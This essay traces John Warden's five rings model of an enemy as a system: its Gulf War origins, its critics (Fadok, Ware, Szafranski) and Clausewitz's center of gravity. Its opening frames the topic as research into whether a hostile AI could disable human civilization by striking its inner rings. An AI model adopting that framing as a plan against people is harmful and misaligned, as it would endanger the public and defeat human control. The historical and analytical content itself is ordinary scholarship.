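# The Five Rings Model: Treating an Enemy as a System

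## Where the five rings model came from and what it claims

The five rings model is a theory of war that John A. Warden III, a US Air Force colonel, developed at the end of the 1980s. Warden held that every enemy, whether a state, a guerrilla movement or a drug cartel, is a system with the same five parts, which he drew as concentric rings. Leadership is at the center, surrounded in order by organic essentials (for a state, chiefly energy, food and money), infrastructure, population and fielded military forces. He argued that an attacker who targets the inner rings can make the enemy give in, or leave it unable to resist, without first defeating its army. The Air Force used a plan based on these ideas as the starting point for its bombing of Iraq in 1991, and American officers have argued about the model ever since.

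People who study AI risk are interested in the model because it is a theory of how to disable an adversary without destroying it. They want to know whether a hostile AI could disable human civilization in the same way. A hostile AI here means an AI system whose goals conflict with human control or survival and that acts against people to achieve them.

### Warden and *The Air Campaign*

Warden graduated from the Air Force Academy in 1965 and flew 266 combat missions in Vietnam in the OV-10 Bronco, a light aircraft from which he directed other pilots' strikes. He came away believing that good tactics could not rescue a bad strategy. At the National War College in the 1980s he wrote a thesis that became his first book, *The Air Campaign: Planning for Combat* (1988). Most of its examples come from World War II, and much of it concerns air superiority, the control of the sky that Warden thought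 an attacker must win before doing anything else. One section is titled "War Can Be Won from the Air".

*Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School* (West, 1999) quotes Warden as dating the rings to debates on the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff in the Pentagon, during the two years before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The version most people cite is his article "The Enemy as a System", published in *Airpower Journal* in spring 1995. So he had the framework before the Gulf War, but he wrote its best-known statement after the war and used the war as evidence in it.

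John Warden's view was a minority one within the US Air Force in 1990. In his foreword to Reynolds's *Heart of the Storm* (1995), a history of the air planning for the Gulf War, General Charles G. Boyd divided American airmen of the time into two groups. A small group wanted to use air power as a single campaign with strategic results. A much larger group saw aircraft as support for an army or a navy, and generally took "strategic" to mean long-range bombers with nuclear weapons.

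US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, took the larger group's approach. Its standing plan for a war in the Gulf followed AirLand Battle, the Army doctrine in which air power served the ground commander. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Strategy of Desert Storm*, aircraft were to hold back an invader until American ground troops arrived, and strikes across the enemy's border came last. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, the command's senior airman, wrote the idea at the bottom of a briefing slide: "Build a hose and point it where the ground commander sees that it's needed."

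### August 1990 and Instant Thunder

Iraqi troops crossed into Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Horner's first proposal was conventional. According to Reynolds, Horner briefed President George H. W. Bush at Camp David two days later on a plan to slow any Iraqi advance into Saudi Arabia by bombing its supply lines.

Warden heard the news on a cruise ship. He was by then in charge of Warfighting Concepts on the Air Staff, where he oversaw Checkmate, a planning cell that the Air Force had created to think about war with the Soviet Union. On Monday 6 August, although nobody had asked him to, he told his division chiefs to start planning the defeat of Iraq from the air. He recalled in an interview for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Instant Thunder and the Roots of Desert Storm* (2026) that he had no idea how he would get anyone to adopt the plan.

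Then General Norman Schwarzkopf, the head of Central Command, telephoned the Air Staff. He had almost no ground forces in the region and would need months to assemble them. He feared that the Iraqi army would keep driving south, and he wanted a way to retaliate if Iraq used chemical weapons. The vice chief of staff, General Mike Loh, took the call and gave Warden a few days to produce a plan. This was irregular because, under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the Air Staff was supposed to organize, train and equip the Air Force, while commanders such as Schwarzkopf planned the wars, and Schwarzkopf already had an air commander in Horner.

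Warden named the plan Instant Thunder as a rebuke to Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign in which Washington gradually increased pressure on North Vietnam in the hope that it would negotiate. His planners worked out what the Iraqi regime depended on, which targets to strike as a result, and what aircraft and weapons they would need. For the briefing to Loh, Warden also listed President Bush's objectives, based on his speeches and public remarks. From these he derived four military aims: to force Iraq out of Kuwait, degrade its offensive capability, secure the region's oil facilities, and render Saddam Hussein ineffective as an Arab leader. He later wrote that a planner should start with the enemy as a whole and the purpose of the war, and consider bombs and airplanes last.

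On 10 August Warden presented the plan to Schwarzkopf. The aim was to cut Saddam off from the rest of the Iraqi system, leaving him blind and isolated, and Warden estimated that this would take six to nine days once the aircraft were in place. Schwarzkopf liked it. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, heard the briefing the next day, nine days into the crisis. He liked it too, but he wanted the Iraqi army destroyed as well. Warden argued against bombing the Iraqi forces in Kuwait. He wanted to leave the army stranded rather than defeat it, and this was the main difference between his theory and ordinary military thinking.

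By the second briefing to Schwarzkopf, on 17 August, the plan called for around 670 aircraft to attack 84 targets, flying 1,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) a day for six days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schwarzkopf of Arabia*. The campaign was meant to eliminate Iraq's strategic command and control, disorient its forces and disrupt its economy.

Schwarzkopf sent Warden on to Riyadh to brief Horner, who criticized the planning, the targeting and the objectives. Warden flew home alone the same day, but Horner kept the three lieutenant colonels who had come with Warden. One of them, David Deptula, became the principal target planner for the war, and Warden continued to send him intelligence and ideas from Washington.

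The Air Force's own histories credit Warden with a good deal of the eventual campaign. According to *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*, the Air Staff based the outline it wrote in ten days on Warden's ideas about centers of gravity, shock and leadership targets, and Horner's command then adopted the outline's targeting philosophy. Air University's *April Doctrine Paragon Col John Warden and Checkmate in Operation Desert Storm* likewise presents Instant Thunder as the origin of the air campaign.

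The more colorful accounts call for some caution. The magazine's 2026 story relies on interviews with Warden and Deptula, who have a stake in how it is told. Reynolds worked from more than 4,000 pages of interview transcripts. But when Lieutenant General Jay Kelley, then commander of Air University, sent the manuscript to the main people in it, most complained of inaccuracies and a bias toward Warden and his team. Reynolds replied that none of the senior officers who received it had supplied proof of an error. The dispute is more about credit and character than the sequence of events, and Warden's influence on the choice of targets seems well established.

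It is unclear whether Warden's theory won the war, because the coalition attacked both the Iraqi system and the Iraqi army. West points out that Instant Thunder became one part of a four-phase plan that included a ground offensive, which Warden had hoped to make unnecessary. Boyd, who was proud of the air campaign, fairly described the range of opinion, from the view that it at least made a nearly bloodless ground operation possible to the view that it won the war by itself.

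### What the theory claims

Warden was commandant of the Air Command and Staff College, the Air Force's school for mid-career officers, when he set out the theory in "The Enemy as a System". He retired that June. The article changes one term from the 1990 version. Warden renamed the second ring from "key production" to "organic essentials" because readers had confused it with ordinary industry. Organic essentials are the inputs and conversion processes the enemy needs to maintain itself.

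Warden's subject is the *strategic entity*, his term for any organization that directs and sustains itself. A state, the Mafia and General Motors all qualify, but an army does not, because it depends on others for its orders and supplies. He defined the term broadly so that his theory would apply to a guerrilla organization as readily as to an industrial power. After he left the Air Force, he started a consulting firm to sell the same way of thinking to businesses.

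On this view, war is a contest over the whole entity. Armies exist to protect their own side's inner rings or to threaten the other side's, and a clash between them is at best a means to that end. Warden supported this with a story about an early world, which he called mythical, where everyone lives in peace until one community decides to take something from its neighbor, such as food or people. The raid succeeds because the neighbor has no army, and the victims raise one only afterwards to guard what they have left. Warden concluded that war against the inner rings came first, and that people came to think of war as a clash of forces only once such forces were common. The story illustrates his point about what armies are for, but it is not evidence about how wars go.

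*Strategic attack* therefore means attacking the enemy as a functioning whole by striking the parts that direct and sustain it, whatever its army is doing. Long range and large bombs do not make an attack strategic in this sense. Warden called the parts worth striking *centers of gravity*, a term from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for the focal point that holds a combatant together.

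The model also ranks the rings, with leadership first because, in Warden's view, only leaders can decide to concede. Clay Chun and Jacqueline Whitt of the US Army War College introduce the theory to students by explaining that a target nearer the center yields a greater effect. They also connect it with effects-based operations, a style of planning that starts from the change wanted in the enemy and works back to the actions expected to cause it.

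Warden saw two ways to win. In the first, the attacker does or threatens enough damage to one or more rings that the enemy's leaders decide to accept the attacker's objectives. This works only if the leaders know what is happening to them, are willing to give in and can still enforce their decision. In the second, the attacker makes it physically impossible for the enemy to resist, whatever its leaders decide. In this condition, called *strategic paralysis*, much of the country may still be standing and its soldiers may be alive and armed, but the parts no longer work together well enough to oppose anyone.

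Warden put his case for the second route as an equation:

(Physical) × (Morale) = Outcome

The physical term covers the things an enemy fights with and lives on, and the morale term covers the will of its people. Because Warden multiplied the two, a physical term close to zero makes the product close to zero, however high morale is. He preferred to target the physical side because he thought an attacker could in principle know it completely, while people differ too much for anyone to predict their morale in a given case. He assigned no units or scale to either term, so the equation cannot be used for calculation. It summarizes an argument that assumes modern fighters can do almost nothing without their machines.

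### The industrial web

The nearest ancestor of the five rings is the "industrial web", a theory developed in the 1930s by instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, the US Army's school for air officers. They held that a modern economy depends on each of its elements, so bombers could disrupt all of it by destroying a few. They had noticed that the lack of one specialized spring, which a single firm made for aircraft propellers, was enough to nullify a large part of American aircraft production. They expected hardship to turn civilians against the war until they forced their government to make peace. Four former instructors wrote the theory into AWPD-1, the American air plan of August 1941, which made Germany's power, transportation and oil industries the main objectives. West compared this theory with Warden's point by point, from the causes of war to the enemy's acceptance of terms,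 and found them more alike than different. In both, the planner finds the vital points of a fragile industrial state and strikes them from the air, bypassing its army. But the instructors aimed at the will of the people, whereas Warden aimed at the leadership and thought attacks on civilian morale unreliable. Most of the instructors also believed that bombers would always get through, while Warden wanted control of the air first. The instructors' theory also required more than the equipment of their time could deliver. In the first half of 1943 the US Eighth Air Force put only 14 percent of its bombs within 1,000 feet of their targets, whereas Warden could count on stealth aircraft and guided weapons that already existed. West did not try to settle whether either theory worked, but his comparison shows that both assume countries are much alike. The instructors surveyed American industry to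 learn where any great power would be weak, supposing that its economy would mirror their own, and Warden wrote half a century later that all countries look about the same at the strategic level.

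## How the model describes an enemy

Warden advised starting with the enemy as a whole because he thought strategists should reason deductively. In the 1995 article he contrasted induction, in which people gather many small facts and look for a pattern, with deduction, in which they start from a general principle and work out the details. He thought early Air Force training taught officers induction, which suits tactics, and that strategists had to learn deduction. He compared deduction to the work of an architect, who lays out a town's schools, houses and businesses, then chooses a style of house, and specifies the bricks last. A bricklayer, in his comparison, knows how to stack bricks but cannot work out from them how the houses should relate to each other.

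A planner who reasons this way needs a general picture to start from. Warden wanted a simple one because nobody can master every system in a country. He pointed out that a planner would need expertise in electricity, computers, mechanics and materials to understand an electrical system from the bottom up, and a country has countless other systems. He accepted that a simple picture would not mirror reality and expected planners to enlarge whichever part they needed to see in detail.

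The comparison with an architect is flattering, though, because architects invent the plan of a town and so can't be wrong about it. A military planner has to discover the plan of a country that other people built. If the planner's general picture is mistaken, the conclusions will be too, and the planner reaches the small facts that could expose the mistake only at the end.

### One list of parts for every system

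Warden introduced his model by comparing an enemy to the human body. The brain, which directs everything, comes first. He grouped the eyes and nerves with it because they bring it information and carry its orders. Food and oxygen come second, along with the vital organs that convert them. He ranked the heart and lungs below the brain because a machine can replace them but not the brain. Bones, blood vessels and muscles come third because the body can work around damage to them. Ordinary cells come fourth, and the body can survive losing a fair portion of them. White blood cells, which defend the rest, come last.

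He then compared the body with three other systems in a table, which is slightly reworded here. He called the last row the "fighting mechanism".

| Ring | Body | State | Drug cartel | Electric grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Brain, with eyes and nerves | Government, with communication and security | Leader, with communication and security | Central control |
| Organic essentials | Food and oxygen, with the organs that convert them | Energy (electricity, oil, food) and money | Coca source and its conversion | Heat or water power in, electricity out |
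| Infrastructure | Blood vessels, bones, muscles | Roads, airfields and factories | Roads, air routes and sea lanes | Power lines |
| Population | Ordinary cells | The country's people | Those who grow, process and distribute the drug | Staff who run the grid |
| Fighting mechanism | White blood cells | Armed forces, police and firefighters | Street soldiers | Repair crews |

A drug cartel is a good test of the model because it looks nothing like a country. At its center are the leader, the communications that carry his orders and the security that keeps him alive. The organic essentials are a supply of coca and the means of turning it into a drug. Warden reasoned that a cartel whose production stopped would not vanish at once, but would have to change dramatically or perish. The infrastructure is the roads, air routes and sea lanes that the product travels along. The population is the people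 who grow, process and distribute it, and the street soldiers protect all the others. The model would lead someone who knew nothing about cartels to ask sensible questions: who decides, what the organization cannot do without, how things move, who does the work and who guards it.

Some parts of the cartel don't fit neatly into the rings. The cartel shares the sea lanes with everyone else, so they are hardly part of it as bones are part of a body. Processors belong to the population, but processing is an organic essential, so the same laboratory can go in either ring depending on whether the planner is considering the workers or the work they do. Warden listed money among a state's essentials but not the cartel's, although a cartel needs to sell its product as much as it needs to make it. Two careful analysts could therefore fill in the same column differently and arrive at different priorities.

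The bottom row is also broader than the term "fielded forces" suggests. It includes firefighters and repair crews, who restore what has been damaged rather than fight. Warden considered this ring the least worth attacking.

### Rings inside rings

Warden meant the model to apply both to a state and to the systems within it. The electric grid, for example, is one of the state's organic essentials, but it also has its own column in the table. He noted that a heart has its own control mechanism, energy supply, vessels, working cells and protective cells, and he concluded that each part of a system tends to resemble the whole. Each ring therefore contains systems that have five rings of their own, a property called recursion.

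He also applied the model to armies. An army is not a strategic entity, but on his account it still has five rings. The commander and his communications are at the center. The second ring is ammunition, fuel and food, the third is the roads, pipelines and other routes used to move these supplies, the fourth is the support staff, and the fifth is the troops, ships and aircraft. A planner whose government forbids attacks on the enemy's inner rings can repeat the analysis on the army alone.

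In *John Boyd and John Warden* (1995), a thesis for which he interviewed both men, Major David Fadok called this repeated division "differentiation", a term from mathematics. The planner keeps splitting rings until the true center of gravity appears, and it may turn out to be a link between two rings. One level of division gives 5 boxes, two give 25, three give 125 and four give 625. Fadok described no test for recognizing the right box, so the planner has to judge when to stop. Dividing a power system into 25 meaningful parts also takes much of the engineering knowledge that Warden hoped a strategist could do without.

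In *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution* (1995), a monograph for the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Major James Riggins objected that nesting the rings makes them all look alike. Four of them keep the enemy running internally, while the armed forces face outward and confront other systems. US Central Command worried in 1990 that the Iraqi army would still threaten coalition troops even if bombing paralyzed the regime behind it, and a planner looking at a diagram of identical rings would have no reason to consider that threat. Riggins also complained that the model does not make planners ask how long a collapse will take. Warden had told them to expect a delay, just as the loss of the Sun would not affect the Earth for about nine minutes, but he offered no way to estimate the delay for a country. Riggins still thought the model valid if planners added information as an element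 and correctly judged what sort of enemy they faced.

### Why the rings come in this order

Warden ordered the rings by importance, number and vulnerability. The most important ring is in the middle. The number of people or facilities grows outward, from one or two leaders to a few dozen organic essentials, many pieces of infrastructure and a very large population. The outer rings are also less vulnerable, largely because an attacker can hit a few dozen things more easily than millions. The armed forces break the numerical pattern, since a country has fewer soldiers than civilians, but Warden put them on the outside because states build armies to withstand attack.

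Vulnerability and number are thus nearly the same reason, and neither is evidence of importance. A country may have only one national theater, for example, but losing it would not shorten a war. Important targets can also be hard to attack, and Warden conceded that leaders had become harder to capture or kill. The order of the rings therefore depends on his judgment of their importance, which he supported mainly by comparing an enemy to a body.

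Warden concluded that the importance of the outer four rings varies by period and society. William the Conqueror, he wrote, could not have hoped to win England in 1066 by attacking its organic essentials or its infrastructure, and had to aim at King Harold. Warden drew one version of the diagram with ellipses to show that the relation between the rings can change. But he held that leadership always comes first and that every state and organization has all five rings, because the rings are a model of systems built around living things of any type. It is hard to see what could count against the claim that all five are always present, since a planner who believed it would keep looking for any ring that seemed to be missing.

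### Physical times morale

Planners use the rings to decide where to look, and Warden used the equation (Physical) × (Morale) = Outcome to argue for what to attack there. He was responding to Napoleon's saying that morale matters three times as much as physical strength. Warden thought this was right for Napoleon's day, when a soldier's main equipment was his own body and nobody could separate his strength from his courage. But he thought machines had changed that, and that the physical side was now probably at least equal to morale. Fadok noted that instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School had earlier used a similar formula, multiplying a nation's war-making capability by its will to resist.

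The equation alone gives no reason to prefer either term, since halving morale would have the same effect as halving the physical side. Warden prefers the physical side on the grounds that a planner can in theory know it.

As an invented example, suppose each term runs from 0 to 1. With morale at 1, cutting the physical term from 1 to 0.1 cuts the outcome from 1 to 0.1. With morale at 0.5, the same attack cuts the outcome from 0.5 to 0.05. The attacker removes nine-tenths of the enemy's strength in both cases without having to know anything about morale.

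This holds only if the two terms are independent, and determined people repair things and improvise. Suppose, then, that after the attack they restore some of what they lost, in proportion to their morale (M), so that the physical term becomes 0.1 + 0.2M. The outcome is now:

M × (0.1 + 0.2M)

This comes to 0.3 with morale at 1, three times what the planner expected, and 0.1 with morale at 0.5. Morale now enters the calculation twice, as the will to fight and as the energy that goes into repairs, so a planner who ignored it would badly misjudge the result. The effect of morale could also favor the attacker if cold and hunger wear down people's will, but the planner would then have to predict morale, which Warden said could not be done in a particular case.

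There are good reasons to doubt that the terms are independent. Misra (2022), writing for the Centre for Air Power Studies, an Indian research institute, treats means and will as produced by the same systems within an organization. Clausewitz described an enemy's power of resistance as the product of two inseparable factors, means and will.

The equation's terms have no units, so nobody can say whether a real attack has brought the physical term to 0.1 or to 0.6, and only zero has a definite meaning. Fadok pointed out that driving the physical term to zero would mean annihilating the enemy system, and that Warden himself dismissed annihilation as rare, difficult, morally troubling and usually not very useful. At any value above zero, morale still affects the result. "Outcome" is also too broad a name for that result, since the equation has no term for the attacker. Fadok called it "combat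 effectiveness", which is closer to what the equation could describe.

This argument supports one of Warden's two routes to victory better than the other. An attacker who wants to leave an enemy physically unable to resist can try to ignore what people think. But making leaders give in requires estimating how much pain they will accept, and Fadok reported that this estimate depends on the leaders' own values. Warden wrote that all actions in war are aimed at the mind of the enemy command or at the enemy system as a whole. Because he recommended attacking minds through physical damage, he could not avoid having to predict how they would respond.

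### When a whole people fights

Warden named one case in which the model becomes less useful: when an entire people rises up against an invader, usually because the invader is so terrible that they see no hope in surrender. If they are motivated enough, they can fight for a long time with whatever resources are naturally available. Each person fights as an individual and becomes in effect a separate strategic entity. Warden thought this possible only in defense. He distinguished it from guerrilla war as Mao Zedong conceived it, which the five rings describe well because an organization with leaders, supplies and fighters directs the struggle.

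Warden presented the general uprising as a special case and gave it one paragraph, but it affects the rest of the theory. In an ordinary war, the attacker has an advantage because the center contains only one or two people. In a general uprising, every person is a center, and attacking a few of them does not stop the others. Motivation turns one system into millions, and Warden put it on the unpredictable side of his equation. A planner therefore cannot be sure beforehand which kind of enemy they will face. The attacker's own conduct may decide it, since Warden gave the invader's cruelty as the cause of such an uprising.

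### Fadok's comparison with Boyd

Fadok compared Warden's theory with that of John Boyd, another Air Force colonel who wanted to paralyze enemies instead of destroying them. Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. A side that goes through the cycle faster and more accurately keeps changing the situation before its opponent can respond. The opponent's picture of events becomes less accurate, confusion spreads and the will to resist collapses. Fadok called Warden's theory "form-oriented" because it describes the parts an enemy has and aims at physical paralysis, whereas Boyd's theory describes a process and aims at the mind.

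Fadok traced the difference between Warden and Boyd to two interpreters of Napoleon. Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss officer, looked for permanent principles that a commander could apply. Clausewitz thought war was too uncertain for rules and that theory should train a commander's judgment. Fadok placed Warden with Jomini and Boyd with Clausewitz. He warned that people exaggerate the contrast, since Jomini himself denied that anyone could reduce war to mathematics. Boyd's biographer Grant Hammond told Fadok, "Boyd knows certainty doesn't exist; Warden wants it to." Fadok thought Boyd's way of thinking and Warden's list of targets complemented each other.

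Fadok argued that even a correct analysis of an enemy does not establish that leadership is the best target, because the leaders may decide one thing and the population or the army another. He also objected that Warden wrote as if only the attacker acts. He cited the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who had complained years earlier that such analysis treats an enemy as a passive set of targets and discourages officers from studying its language, politics and culture.

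Fadok also recorded Warden's defense that the basic diagram is only a starting point, and that planners should find the relationships peculiar to a society as they divide each ring. This is a fair reply to the charge that five rings are too few to describe a country, but a weaker one to the criticism that the model treats the enemy as passive. A diagram with 625 boxes still describes the enemy at one moment and leaves out what people will do next.

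### Does a society have a brain?

Lewis Ware, a civilian scholar at Maxwell Air Force Base, took up the comparison with a body in "Ware on Warden", an essay in Airpower Journal (1995). He argued that a model should explain how things behave and help people predict what they will do. In his view, the five rings are a schematic diagram, which reduces an enemy to a skeleton so that planners can apply force to it efficiently. He granted that this has great practical value. But he saw war as something people do together, and he called the enemy in the diagram "desocialized" because the diagram leaves out how people cooperate, why they fight and how they might stop.

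Ware objected that Warden had assumed the connections between the rings without demonstrating them. Physiologists can explain why a shot to the brain stops the whole body. Warden's followers inferred that damage to one ring of a country must harm the others, but they had observed only that some events came after others. If every ring is attacked at once and the enemy collapses, nobody can tell which ring was responsible, and the ranking of the rings has played no part. Ware accepted that the Gulf War bombing may have degraded Iraq as a system, but pointed out that the Instant Thunder strikes did not end the fighting on their own.

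The comparison of a society's leadership to a brain holds only if all direction passes through the leadership, nothing can replace it, and the other parts of the society cannot act without it. Governments partly meet these conditions, since in many countries only a few people can order an army to attack or agree to surrender. But farmers can plant and neighbors can share food without orders from the capital, and a deputy can take over from a minister, while no other organ can take over from a brain. The leadership also does not always act as one mind. Warden told Fadok that planners could analyze it as a single rational actor, as organizations following their routines, or as officials bargaining with one another.

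The model's recursion makes the difficulty worse. Warden wrote that every subsystem has a human being at its center who gives it direction. If so, a country has thousands of leaders, and some of them can make decisions on their own when they lose contact with the capital. Unlike the mechanism that controls a heart, which cannot run a body, a provincial governor can run a province.

Warden argued that every system has an organizing center by definition, and he gave the Sun and the nucleus of an atom as further examples. The term then covers two very different kinds of control, since the Sun holds the planets in orbit without making decisions, while Warden ranked human leaders first because they can decide to concede.

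Not all bodies work as the comparison requires. The philosopher Herbert Spencer also likened society to a living thing in his 1860 essay *The Social Organism*, but he thought it obvious that constitutions grow and that nobody makes them. In *Herbert Spencer and the Disunity of the Social Organism*, the historian James Elwick explains that Spencer knew of research on invertebrates that many naturalists regarded as compound creatures, whose parts had a surprising degree of independence. Spencer often pictured an organism as a political assembly in which each part acts in its own interest. A model of society based on one of those animals would not have a single point at its center.

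The comparison with a human body therefore fits a highly centralized government directing a conventional war best, and it becomes weaker as more people can act without instructions. Ware similarly thought the rings could work only against an enemy organized as a state, with the industry to equip conventional forces.

### The defense that a model need only be useful

Colonel Richard Szafranski answered Ware in the same issue of Airpower Journal. He retold the old story that engineers can prove bees cannot fly, though bees fly anyway. He argued that the air campaign against Iraq had worked by most measures, so why it worked mattered much less. He valued the rings as a guide to choosing targets and did not insist that they describe an enemy accurately. Szafranski counted himself among the critics, but he thought an imperfect model was better than none, and said Ware had offered no alternative.

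He complicated this defense in his own article by reporting that the planners who worked in Riyadh said they had not explicitly used the five rings. If they were right, the success of the bombing is weak evidence that the diagram is useful, although Warden's broader ideas had reached them through Instant Thunder. Szafranski also suggested that the rings were an explanation devised after the war. That is probably wrong, since Fadok dated them to late 1988.

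How accurate the rings need to be depends on how planners use them. As a checklist, they only have to remind planners to ask about things they might otherwise forget, and they do that well for a cartel as well as a country. Warden also used them to set priorities, starting with the innermost ring. A planner who follows that order gives up other targets, so a wrong ranking does harm, and Szafranski's claim that the template "does no real harm" is false for this use. Defending the ranking requires evidence that striking nearer the center produces larger effects.

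## Clausewitz's center of gravity and how US doctrine made it a target

Warden took the term "center of gravity" from Clausewitz, who used it in *On War*, the unfinished treatise that his widow published in 1832. Clausewitz had considered when a blow to one part of an enemy does far more than a blow to another, and he applied the term only to an enemy unified enough for damage in one place to affect the rest. American officers adopted the term in the 1980s but mostly dropped this condition.

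### The mechanical image

Clausewitz's word was *Schwerpunkt*, which means center of gravity in physics and, more loosely, the main point of anything. In *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity* (2003), Antulio Echevarria, a US Army officer and historian at the Army War College, counted more than fifty uses of the word in *On War*. He thought Clausewitz had probably picked up the idea from lectures by Paul Erman, a physicist at the Prussian war college, which Clausewitz directed from 1818 to 1830.

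Gravity pulls on every particle of an object, but physicists can treat the whole weight as if it acted at a single point, the center of gravity. This point can lie outside the object: a boomerang's is in the empty space between its arms. A standing soldier's is roughly behind his navel, and it moves when he raises his arms or puts on a rucksack. He topples once it is no longer above his feet or the ground between them, and a push in any of several places can make that happen. The center of gravity depends on how weight is distributed and is not a separate part that someone could remove.

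Clausewitz applied this image to war in Book VI, on defense. James Schneider and Lawrence Izzo, in *Clausewitz's Elusive Center of Gravity* (1987), explained the practical problem behind it. A defender can concentrate his army but not his land, so he usually has to divide the army to protect the land. Clausewitz wrote that the army is likely to be so concentrated that its defeat decides everything only in a small, compact state. Elsewhere, an attacker has to consider how far the effects of one victory will spread. Clausewitz answered that they spread furthest when the attacker strikes where the enemy's forces are most concentrated, and he compared that place to a center of gravity.

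Clausewitz held that the forces of a combatant, whether one state or an alliance, have a certain unity and therefore a certain *Zusammenhang*, which Echevarria translated as interdependence or connectivity. The comparison applies only where this connection exists, and the strength of the connection limits how much a blow at the center can achieve.

### What Clausewitz counted as a center

In Book VIII, on war plans, Clausewitz extended the center of gravity well beyond concentrations of troops. He told the planner to start from the dominant conditions of both states. A center on which the whole depends emerges from these conditions, and the attacker should direct everything against it. If the enemy loses balance, the attacker should keep striking to give him no time to recover.

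Clausewitz identified the army as the center of gravity for Alexander the Great, Gustavus Adolphus, Charles XII of Sweden and Frederick the Great, because they would have failed without it. In a state torn by factions, the center of gravity is usually the capital. In a small state that relies on a powerful protector, it is the protector's army. In an alliance, it is the interest the members share, and in a popular uprising, it is the leaders and public opinion.

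These examples fit Warden's rings badly. The four commanders' centers of gravity were in Warden's outermost and least important ring. Leaders appear in the list only for popular uprisings, the one case in which Warden thought an enemy had no single center. And a shared interest does not fit into any one country's rings.

Clausewitz gives a revealing example in an earlier chapter on judging past campaigns. In February 1814 Napoleon faced a Prussian army under Gebhard von Blücher and a larger Austrian one under Karl Philipp Schwarzenberg. He beat Blücher, then turned and drove Schwarzenberg back, but he destroyed neither army, and a month later they defeated him. Clausewitz thought Napoleon should have kept attacking Blücher until the Prussians were finished, though most people considered the campaign brilliant. He reasoned that Blücher had fewer men but was the more enterprising commander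 and pulled the others along with him, so the Austrians would have withdrawn once he was beaten. Nobody can test that claim, but it shows that Clausewitz did not simply look for the largest army.

Clausewitz also accepted that an enemy might have several centers. The planner should trace the enemy's power back to as few centers as possible, ideally one. Clausewitz wrote that success in this depends on how politically united the enemy is and where its armies are. Echevarria gives the example of Germany in World War I, which faced one center in the west, formed by Britain and France, and another in Russia.

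Scholars disagree about which wars the idea applies to. Echevarria argued that Clausewitz meant it only for wars in which the attacker wants to defeat the enemy completely, since striking a center of gravity is supposed to cause total collapse, which an attacker with a smaller aim may not want. In *The Center of Gravity Concept*, a 2013 monograph for the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Major Shayla Potter interpreted the concept as covering limited wars too. If Echevarria is right, planners should not have looked for a center of gravity in the Gulf War, because the coalition had limited aims.

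### Neither a strength nor a weakness

American officers mostly read *On War* in the 1976 translation by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, which Echevarria thought had misled them. In one passage of Book VIII, Clausewitz advises tracing the enemy's strength back to the fewest possible *Schwerpunkte*, or centers of gravity, which the translators rendered as "sources". Clausewitz never used *Quelle*, the German word for source, in this context, and he never directly equated a center of gravity with a strength. Echevarria preferred "focal point" to Howard and Paret's "hub of all power and movement".

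He explained the difference with the soldier. A soldier's strength may come from his muscles, his brain or his weapons, and he needs balance to use any of them, but balance is not itself a strength. It also has little to do with a weakness such as lacking a weapon. On this reading, a center of gravity is whatever holds a combatant together and gives its parts a common direction. It may be vulnerable, in the sense of being open to attack, without being a weak point.

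The evidence about translation is strong, since anyone who reads German can check it. Echevarria's own definition is less well supported. Clausewitz wrote in Book VI that the center lies where the forces are most concentrated, and Echevarria had to read this as meaning whatever makes them concentrate. The case of Blücher supports him, but he conceded that someone could go further and call Blücher's desire to beat the French the real center, and it is hard to see where this reasoning should stop. Clausewitz also called the main battle the true center of gravity of a war, which fits the loose meaning of *Schwerpunkt*, "main point", better than a force that holds things together.

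Echevarria's later example, al-Qaeda, shows the same difficulty. He identified the group's center of gravity as its members' shared hatred of apostasy, and thought diplomacy and information would do more against it than military action. He also warned that defeating the group in Afghanistan might not cause its cells in Europe or Singapore to collapse. But people can share a belief without depending on each other. If the cells could carry on separately, the network may have had no center of gravity by Clausewitz's condition.

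Potter cited another reading, by the historian Milan Vego, who took the term to mean the enemy's weight of effort, the place where he has put most of his combat forces. German officers came to use *Schwerpunkt* in much the same way for their own side, to mean the place where a commander chooses to concentrate. Mantovani and Wyss (2024), in *Schwerpunkt and the center of gravity in comparative perspective*, traced the German and American concepts from Clausewitz to current doctrine and concluded that they share an origin but rest on different assumptions and traditions. A German commander decides where his *Schwerpunkt* will be, whereas an American planner tries to find where the enemy's center of gravity already is, and can be wrong about it.

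### How the American services redefined the term

For most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, soldiers took the center of gravity to be the main enemy force. That changed when the US Army rewrote its doctrine in the 1980s. Its 1986 field manual called the concept the key to all operational design, but allowed a center of gravity to be a piece of terrain, a boundary between army groups or a supply line. Echevarria (2012), in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy*, recalled the complaint that the term had come to mean "anything worthy of being attacked".

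Each service then adapted the concept to its own work. The Marine Corps, a small force that prefers to strike at weaknesses, first defined centers of gravity as the enemy's key vulnerabilities, but by 1997 it defined them as important sources of strength. The Army looked for a single source of strength, normally the main capability that stood in its way. The Navy also insisted on only one, which it described as something the enemy needed to continue operations. Air Force planners, who thought in terms of targets, saw many critical points that aircraft could attack. Echevarria suspected that the definitions mainly reflected what each service wanted to believe about itself and its opponents.

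The Joint Staff tried to bring these versions together. In 1995 it defined centers of gravity as the characteristics, capabilities or locations from which a force derives its freedom of action, physical strength or will to fight. By 2011 the definition had become a "source of power" that gives a combatant "moral or physical strength, freedom of action, or will to act". The 2020 edition of Joint Publication 5-0, the US manual on joint planning, kept that definition. It is the newest edition openly available, but there may be a later one, because only holders of a military access card can see the full list of publications in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*.

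The 2020 manual also lists twelve characteristics of a center of gravity. According to Norman Mitchell's *Can Clausewitz's "Center of Gravity" Survive the Digital Age?* (2026), these include existing at every level of warfare, containing many intangible elements at the strategic level, being mostly physical at lower levels, and shifting over time. A planning team could make almost any choice of center of gravity fit such a list.

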